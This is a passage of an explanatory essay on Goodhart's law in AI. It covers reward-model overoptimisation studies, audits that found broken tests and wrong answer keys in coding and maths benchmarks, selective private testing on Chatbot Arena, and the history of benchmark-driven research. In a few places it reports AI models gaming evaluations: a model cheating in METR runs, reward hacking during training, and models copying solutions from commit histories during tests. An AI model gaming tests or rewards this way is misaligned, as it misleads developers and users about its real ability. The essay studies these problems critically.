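El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They found that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form. If the errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution, and their tail is thicker than the goal's, score and goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. This fits the result of Kwa and colleagues, because if ability first rises with the score and then falls back to the average, higher scores must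 go with lower ability somewhere near the top.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate roughly how strictly we can select when a measure has such errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% may already be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely, we would need a correlation of about 0.99995. Few correlations quoted in defence of a benchmark are that high, though many benchmarks won't have errors of this kind.

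Whether real errors have heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models. Developers train such models to predict which answers people prefer, then use them to score another model's answers. In tens of thousands of sampled texts, the scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although one test was ambiguous. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes common open reward models as often light-tailed on familiar prompts, and the heavy tails in its experiments had to be created artificially.

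This is somewhat reassuring about reward models, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality, as their favourable results require. Benchmark scores may also behave differently from reward models. A single leaked answer file can put a poor system at the top of a ranking, and the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated changed METR's estimate more than twentyfold.

### Moving effort towards what counts

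People change what they do when they know which results will count. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on her pupils' test results. If the tasks compete for the same hours, a bigger reward for measured work means the employee gives up more by spending an hour on unmeasured work, so she shifts her effort to the measured tasks.

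Suppose a team has ten weeks to divide between coding ability, which a benchmark measures perfectly, and clear explanations, which nobody measures. Let the product's value to users be √*x* + √*y*, where *x* is the weeks spent on coding and *y* the weeks spent on explanations, so each kind of work has diminishing returns. A team that cares only about users will spend five weeks on each and produce a value of 4.47. If a bonus leads the team to give coding twice as much weight, it will spend eight weeks on coding and two on explanations. The coding part of the value goes up by 26%, but the total falls to 4.24.

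The benchmark measures coding ability correctly throughout this example, and the product still gets worse, so a more accurate coding test wouldn't help.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should weaken the incentive for measured work when the competing tasks are hard to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best. The argument depends on people doing some unmeasured work without a reward, which seems true of most engineers and teachers but not of everyone. The amount of extra effort the reward brings out also matters. If the bonus made the team do twelve weeks' worth of work instead of ten, the team would spend 9.6 of them on coding, and the total value would rise to 4.65, more than without the bonus.

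### What researchers have measured

Reward models let researchers observe Goodhart's law in an experiment. Developers use them to train chatbots because asking people about every answer would be too slow and expensive. The chatbot then optimises a proxy for human approval, and it may find answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a model writes *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, as in picking the best of 100 systems. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it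 produces answers with higher proxy scores.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues found formulas that fitted the gold score, *R*, well:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started (the square root of a statistical quantity called KL divergence). α describes how much each step helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is much stronger evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

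A larger proxy model or more training data made the eventual decline milder. When the model being trained was larger, it gained less from optimisation but overoptimised no more than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues also used the formula for E[*A* | *S*] to interpret the curves. If normal errors had been the only problem, the gold score could not have fallen as the proxy score rose. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart and thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart. Given METR's findings, that assumption would be unsafe for current models.

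Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. The problem therefore doesn't depend on training the model to maximize an explicit score.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that most of the harm from optimising against a proxy comes from its mistakes about the best answers. When a proxy ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly and misgraded the rest, performance still came close to the best possible after moderate optimisation. When the proxy misgraded the best answers, performance could look acceptable at first and then collapse. This suggests that a benchmark's accuracy across all models matters less than its accuracy among the few that might win.

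Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a much larger gold model (70 billion parameters) and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest gold score a proxy could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data raised that score by less than the one before. They compare the process to choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. This is close to the example of the 100 systems, where *m* also grows roughly with the square root of a logarithm. Their data clearly rule out growth in proportion to the number of comparisons, but leave the exact curve less certain, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy models about equally well. A model again did the rating, so nobody yet knows whether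 the same law holds for human raters.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy fell while its proxy reward rose during training. On 320 held-out questions, it went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only four, a net loss of 43 percentage points. Its answers also became longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps. This is a single training run, but it shows that developers can't count on a long period of improvement before the decline.

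*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared reward models that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores with others that also learned from its written comments. With scores alone, overoptimisation began within 200 training steps in every round, even after researchers had updated the reward model. The version with comments resisted overoptimisation significantly better, perhaps because a learner gets more information from the reasons for a mark than from the mark itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on fresh human feedback does slow overoptimisation, but that each round brings smaller gains.

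### How fast a measure fails

A laboratory can't use Goodhart's law to predict whether a benchmark will mislead after a week or ten years, or whether the damage will be slight or complete. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for their own reward models only because they had measured α and β, and nobody can derive such constants for a new benchmark from the law.

Not every imperfect measure follows their curve. Wahi summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that the true reward under an imperfect proxy can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. He gives the example of an evaluator that scores every answer five points too high. All of its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper mostly about catastrophic failures, also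 warns that the four mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful.

The historical evidence is also mixed. Koltun and Hafner (2021) found that the h-index, which rates scientists by their citations, had become a worse guide to who wins scientific awards, though changing habits of co-authorship may explain part of the decline. But after researchers had competed for years on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, models kept largely the same ranking when retested on new images.

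The manager can get some idea of how much luck raised the winning version's score by giving it a new test of the same kind. If luck was the only problem in the example of the 100 systems, the winner should score about 1.77 the second time, because the new errors will average out to zero. But a second test will repeat any error that it shares with the first. Wahi's system would probably have passed about 80% of the time again if the same judge had marked a new set of explanations. Only a check on the defects themselves could have shown that the system was no better at finding them.

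## How have AI benchmark scores come apart from ability in practice?

Researchers have checked several of the best-known AI benchmarks by rereading the tasks, correcting the answers, and asking working programmers to judge code that had already passed. Some of the faults they found raise scores and others lower them, and one benchmark can have both kinds. A fault that affects some models more than others can lead the hospital's buyer to pick the worse product.

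### Unfair tests and remembered answers

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to fix flaws in the original SWE-bench of 2023. The original graded each patch (a proposed change to the code) with hidden tests that the project's programmers had written for their own solution, and some of these tests rejected good patches. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI promised a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software problems.

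OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified eighteen months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. It had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked any fault the engineers reported.

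They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task never mentioned. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that gave the function any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task hadn't described. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

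OpenAI audited only problems on which a strong model had struggled, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If no fair attempt could pass those 82, the highest score a model could honestly earn was about 84%. The leading model already had 80.9%, so the benchmark was close to saturation even though the top score was almost 20 points below 100%.

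Unfair tests lower the score of a model that works only from the task description, but a model trained on the original repair can pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Those 31 tasks added 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't show that GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, and a model could guess some of the missing details.

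Unfair tests and memorized answers can together change a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, 82 of them with unfair tests, and two models each solve 376 of the other 418. The first model fails all 82 and scores 75.2%. The second remembers the answers to 31 of the 82 and scores 81.4%. The second model would still rank higher if it solved 20 fewer of the 418.

To find out how common such exposure was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task and its official solution, and could change its approach over 15 turns to elicit what each model had memorised. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or solutions. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini gave details of a task and its solution from the task's identifier alone. Because GPT-5's prompts could have accidentally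 revealed the answers, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for this. The test showed that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points each gained from it, so nobody can use the results to correct the leaderboard.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since contamination can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI's evidence also counted against its own model.

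In a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks, Riddell, Ni and Cohan found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most like the training data and on those least like it (cited in Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Problems with many near-copies online may also be easier, so exposure to them in training may not explain the whole gap.

In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) used models' answers to look for contamination, meaning that a model had seen the test questions in training. They told copies of a model to delete parts of a question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, then gave the combined results to another copy to answer. They reasoned that if this copy did better than it had on the intact question, the fragments had probably helped it recall the question from training.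 On 100 multiple-choice questions, many models did better, by varying amounts, which suggests that some models' scores can deserve less trust than the same scores from others. This evidence is indirect, because several rewordings of a question might also help a model that has never seen it.

### The replacement for SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, made with Claude's help. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. One task required a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests would fail any correct solution, because the programmers had written them to match a mistake in their own code.

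OpenAI reached a similar view in July 2026, when it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this estimate. The best models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, classed 200 as broken (27.4% of the full set). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they classed 249 as broken (34.1%).

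The engineers thought lenient tests were the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks. If the other broken tasks had all rejected valid solutions, no model could have scored much more than 75% without luck or inside knowledge. The best models scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair, perhaps because their solutions happened to match the hidden requirements or because they had seen the originals. The engineers may also have been too harsh.

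Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company had found models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every past change to the code. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the harness, the software that runs the test. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the date of the bug report and cuts off network access. Copying can also distort a ranking, because only models that look through the history benefit from it.

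### Wrong answers in the answer key

Answer keys can be wrong even for mathematics problems with one right answer. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original problems by expert mathematicians, which typically take a researcher several hours each. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

By the time Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June, the share of problems known to have errors had grown to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338 of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

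Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest that draws on Epoch AI's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. We would expect scores to rise, because a wrong answer key marks some correct answers as wrong. The errors therefore seem to have done little harm to the comparison between models, although they made every score too low as a measure of mathematical ability.

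They also obscured how close the best models were to a perfect score. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected Tier 4 in June with 88%. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 remaining problems and normally tests models on the other 41, so a better model could improve on that score by solving only about five more. Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so one lucky answer could produce a lead of that size.

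OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) report that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a striking FrontierMath score in December 2024, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Access to problems isn't evidence of training on them, so Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But outsiders had no way to rule out such training, and any advantage would have gone to OpenAI alone.

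### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena uses visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types in a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. New requests arrive every day, so leaked answers are much less of a problem than with a fixed set of questions.

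In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site's scores could also mislead because it had let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. They combined records of two million votes on 243 models with a sample of the site's activity from January to March 2025. In those three months, Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had ten. Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic laboratories.

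To measure the advantage, they entered one of their own models twice under different names. The identical copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The margin of error on the identical copies was about 20 points either way, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. A company that entered 27 identical copies under these conditions could expect its best score to be roughly 20 points too high through luck alone, as in the example of the 100 systems. New votes on the released model would gradually correct for that luck, but not for a chattier style that pleases voters without otherwise helping users.

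LMArena, which runs the site, disputed several of the figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to the claim that private testing could add 100 points, saying that the numbers behind it had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena. Those numbers came from a simulation, and Singh and colleagues report its results inconsistently, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The experiment with real entries is better evidence. LMArena also put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%. Much of that dispute is about definitions. Singh and colleagues reported that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, received another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

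The site also said it publishes scores only for models that companies release. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that this missed the main point, because a company could still enter dozens of models and release whichever scored highest.

Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its users' requests, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The researchers disclose their own interest in the matter. Several work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site was showing their own model less often than its rivals.

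In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on Chatbot Arena, but people who tried the released model couldn't see why. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely explanation is that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". The ranking may have been correct for the version tested, but the public couldn't use that version.

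Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft treat this as an admission of manipulation. LeCun had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen it happen. Users had already noticed the mismatch, so the case against the Arena score doesn't depend on his account.

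LMArena has since tightened its procedures. Its September 2025 policy restricts the leaderboard to generally available models and commits the site to publicly logging every change to its methods.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

Even a fair and secret test can cover only part of what a job requires. SWE-bench Verified, for example, checks only whether a code change passes a set of tests. A programmer who contributes a fix to an open-source project also has to satisfy its maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. They care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

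For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, though the projects had accepted them all years before. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score of 50%.

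After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without it, the difference was about 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests. Sometimes they objected to the style of the code, but they also rejected patches that broke something else or failed to fix the original fault.

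METR's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, since OpenAI complained mainly that the tests rejected good work. But when METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 faults, they found only one fault for which the tests had rejected a patch they would accept. The results probably differ because OpenAI chose problems that had defeated a strong model, and because the two organisations asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether a working patch could fail the tests, while METR asked whether the patch would be acceptable to maintainers, who may reject code that works.

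Models with similar test results can also differ by maintainers' standards. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems in METR's sample and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. A team could ignore this difference if it wants working prototypes, but probably shouldn't if it has to maintain the code for ten years.

METR notes several limits to the result. The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after comments, and better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Scores from maintainers appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points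 and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had led the field at their release.

### How much of the progress is real

Defenders of benchmarks can point out that we know about these faults because people who build or use benchmarks looked for them. OpenAI publicly disowned a benchmark it had created, then retracted its advice about the replacement. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, published the number of errors, and kept the old version available for comparison. AI has also made such audits easier, since agents can now read hundreds of tasks closely enough to find faults that reviewers missed.

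But the audits have tended to come late. OpenAI examined the hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified only when progress had slowed near the top. By then, companies had been citing the scores in their announcements for eighteen months. Ganhotra adds that OpenAI published its overall findings on both SWE-bench sets but not its verdict on each task, so other researchers can't recalculate old scores with the broken tasks removed. Less famous benchmarks may never be audited. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which just under half had no evidence or argument that they measured what they were said to measure.

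Newer models still do better when these faults are corrected. In METR's study, maintainers' scores were lower than the test scores, but they also rose from older models to newer ones. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3's private games, and both used the same harness, so neither published answers nor a change of software can explain the gain.

Outsiders can't inspect private tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or who had vetted it. The tasks may well be fresh and fair, but no one outside the company can verify that.

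Testing models on unsolved mathematics problems avoids both leaked answers and the need to keep questions secret. Epoch AI now tests models on open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the problems had solutions, including any found without AI. Going by the dates developers publish, all of these solutions are more recent than the training data of every model Epoch AI had tested, so no model could have memorised one. For solutions from its own attempts, Epoch AI links to the transcript and a computer-checkable proof, where these have been published. A computer can check such a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable way to check a summary of a patient's notes.

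## Do benchmarks decide what researchers work on?

If researchers prefer problems on which they can demonstrate an improvement, they will spend more time on mathematical proofs than on summaries of patients' notes, even if hospitals badly need better summaries. Critics of benchmarks believe that this preference has narrowed the problems and methods researchers choose across the whole field. There is good evidence that research has become concentrated, but it is much harder to show that benchmarks caused this.

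### A contest between speech recognisers

AI researchers worked without benchmarks for about thirty years. Koch and Peterson (2024) trace this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using 45 interviews, archives and a count of published papers. From the 1960s, the US defence research agency DARPA gave large grants to a few eminent researchers and let them decide how to spend the money. Those researchers could not agree on what intelligence was. Some wanted machines to reason by formal logic, others wanted to imitate human problem-solving, and a few tried to copy the brain's networks of neurons. They demonstrated their approaches on small puzzles, but methods that worked on a puzzle rarely worked on larger problems. DARPA's programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched the researchers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness" during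 presentations.

In 1985, Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Every team's system would transcribe the same recordings, new to all the systems, and DARPA would count the words it got right. The most accurate team would get the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. This arrangement became the common task framework, in which everyone works on the same task with the same data, and a fixed rule scores the results on examples the organisers have held back.

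Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987, between two systems. Carnegie Mellon University's system relied on written rules, while the one from the company BBN Technologies used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which words are most likely. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won by a small margin. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rule-based system easily. The test was crude because it counted correct words without considering their meaning or importance, but it settled a dispute that researchers had failed to resolve through years of argument.

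The statistician David Donoho defends the modern form of this arrangement, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility". When researchers share their data and code and compete on the same challenge, others can check a result by rerunning it and improve on it without starting over. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the field relies too heavily on benchmarks, but they still call this benefit "real and valuable".

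Shared tests can also help outsiders. Edward Feigenbaum, who received DARPA money in the earlier period, recalled people complaining that you were "in" if you had studied with one of a few famous professors. Under Sears's rules, a team with an unfashionable method could win the grant by transcribing more words correctly.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where the computer scientist Moritz Hardt studies benchmarks, defends them more cautiously. Its *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts the main scientific and ethical complaints but says benchmarks have undeniably driven progress. Its *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes them as the only restraint on a field where otherwise "anything goes". It adds that researchers still don't fully understand why the rankings should be reliable when so many people reuse the same test.

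In DARPA's contest, the funder decided what researchers worked on. The agency chose speech recognition, divided it into tasks and paid the winner. Researchers worked on transcription because DARPA wanted it and used the benchmark to get it. One researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade, but money was scarce and people took part.

### Why one method took over

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways for scientists to judge results. In what they call organic evaluation, researchers review, cite, adopt or ignore one another's work, and over several years they weigh whether it is accurate, simple, cheap and easy to explain. In formal evaluation, an organiser picks one or two of these qualities and measures them immediately. Koch and Peterson argue that AI researchers gradually replaced organic evaluation with formal evaluation.

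The change is visible in how researchers presented their results. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of examples it has learned from. Suppose one method reaches 90% accuracy after a thousand examples and another reaches 92% after a million. A reader can see from the curves that the first method would suit a hospital with few records. Most later papers instead printed a table of final accuracies with the best figure in bold, which would show only that the second method scored higher.

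In the 2012 ImageNet competition, teams competed to identify the objects in photographs. The winner, AlexNet, was a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below any rival's. AlexNet's design was close to one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, but its builders trained it on graphics chips, and it had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's. Researchers concluded that they could keep raising their scores by making networks larger and giving them more data.

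Koch and Peterson counted papers on five approaches to AI among 90,000 from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew. They attribute this partly to careers. If a researcher needs a record score to publish in a good venue, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method that holds the record. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation at least guaranteed some improvement, while nobody could predict an intellectual breakthrough.

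Benchmarks had organised much of the field since the early 1990s, yet for the next two decades researchers worked on decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks side by side, all reasonably competitive in accuracy. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this and credit the variety to limited computing power and to reviewers and theorists who still cared about qualities besides accuracy. Benchmarks therefore can't have narrowed the field by themselves. Researchers also needed a method that could exploit much larger computers and datasets, and someone to pay for them. By 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion on AI research, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government.

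*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the same study, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks favour deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) because they reward accuracy, and deep learning makes researchers more dependent on benchmarks. A reviewer can examine the reasoning in a small decision tree but not in a network with millions of connections, so the reviewer has to rely on the network's score. This account fits the timing better than the claim in the University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning* that the move from peer review to benchmarking was pivotal in the narrowing.

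Even so, we don't know what researchers would have done without the benchmarks. Companies that wanted to sort photographs or transcribe speech would have noticed that neural networks did it better, and many researchers would have moved to neural networks because the money was there. Some of the narrowing may have come from researchers discovering which approach worked.

### A few popular datasets and a long tail

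Researchers have also counted which benchmarks people use. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition and machine translation, and looked at trends from 2015 to 2020. For each task, they measured how unevenly the papers were spread over the available datasets, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

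*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| ÷ (2*n*² × mean(*x*))

Here *n* is the number of datasets and *x*ᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*. The sum runs over all pairs of datasets. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by *n* ÷ (*n* − 1) because the plain formula is biased when there are few datasets. A coefficient of 0 means researchers used every dataset equally, and 1 means they used only one.

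In 2020, the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for dataset use, the same as a task whose five datasets were used 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years. The trend was weaker for language tasks, where its direction depended on the details of the statistical model.

Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In half of the communities, at least 57.8% of the papers did so. Only about 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for that task. Most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but used their own less. Someone who builds a more suitable benchmark therefore can't assume that others will adopt it.

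Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of all the uses. One of the researchers told AIhub that the study compared roughly 400 institutions. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, found a similar pattern in a different catalogue. More than 150 organisations had released large models by the end of 2024, but influence over benchmarks had a Gini coefficient of 0.89. Cebrian and colleagues estimated influence mainly from citations and programmers' ratings. They asked a language model to supply each author's institution and didn't reconcile different names for the same institution, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

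Koch and colleagues suggest that a few institutions may shape the field's agenda through benchmarks, but say that evidence for this is beyond the scope of their study. They also give harmless reasons for concentration. A large dataset is expensive to make, some data, such as medical records, is available to only a few institutions, and researchers can't compare their results unless many of them use the same test. To show that benchmarks had changed the agenda, someone would have to find out what the same researchers would have studied without them.

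Benchmark use in AI companies' announcements seems at first to be scattered. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. But a few, such as GPQA Diamond, were common to many developers.

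The two studies can be reconciled, because a field can have many benchmarks that hardly anybody uses and still focus mostly on a few. Suppose companies highlight ten benchmarks, six of them in one announcement each and four in 30 each. Most of these benchmarks appear only once, which suggests fragmentation, but the corrected Gini coefficient is 0.61, slightly above the median that Koch and colleagues found. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether companies' benchmarks are more or less concentrated than researchers' datasets were in 2020. The samples also differ, since one covers research papers sorted by task and the other covers publicity for general-purpose models.

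The announcements complicate the view that benchmarks steer research. Baack and colleagues think companies select the benchmarks they highlight to present their models well. If a company builds a model, runs 100 tests and advertises the best 15 results, it has chosen those benchmarks to suit the model. It may well have trained the model with other tests in mind, but we can't tell which from its announcement.

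Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks as testing mathematics at least in part. We would expect this if developers favoured work with checkable answers, but they might just advertise mathematics because customers find it impressive. Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Across all the highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% of authors came from industry and 39.0% from academia. For benchmarks that were new in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, industry's share of authors was 64.5%. Organisations that pay for research often choose how others will judge it, as in DARPA's contests.

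Benchmarks have also led many researchers to build new ones. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) used a language model to sort about 66,000 papers from six major AI conferences between 2023 and 2026. It found that 6,181 of them, or about one in eleven, had a new benchmark or a similar resource as their main contribution. The count is approximate because the model worked from titles and abstracts. Still, thousands of such papers are hard to explain unless the demand for tests has influenced what researchers work on.

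### Ideas that pay off late

The harm from concentration depends on whether researchers chose the right ideas. Lotfi and colleagues worry about ideas whose value nobody can measure yet. They borrow the biological term exaptation, for a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. Some jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals, for example, became part of the middle ear. People can also find new uses for ideas. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry in 1854 with no physical use in mind, and Einstein needed it for general relativity sixty years later.

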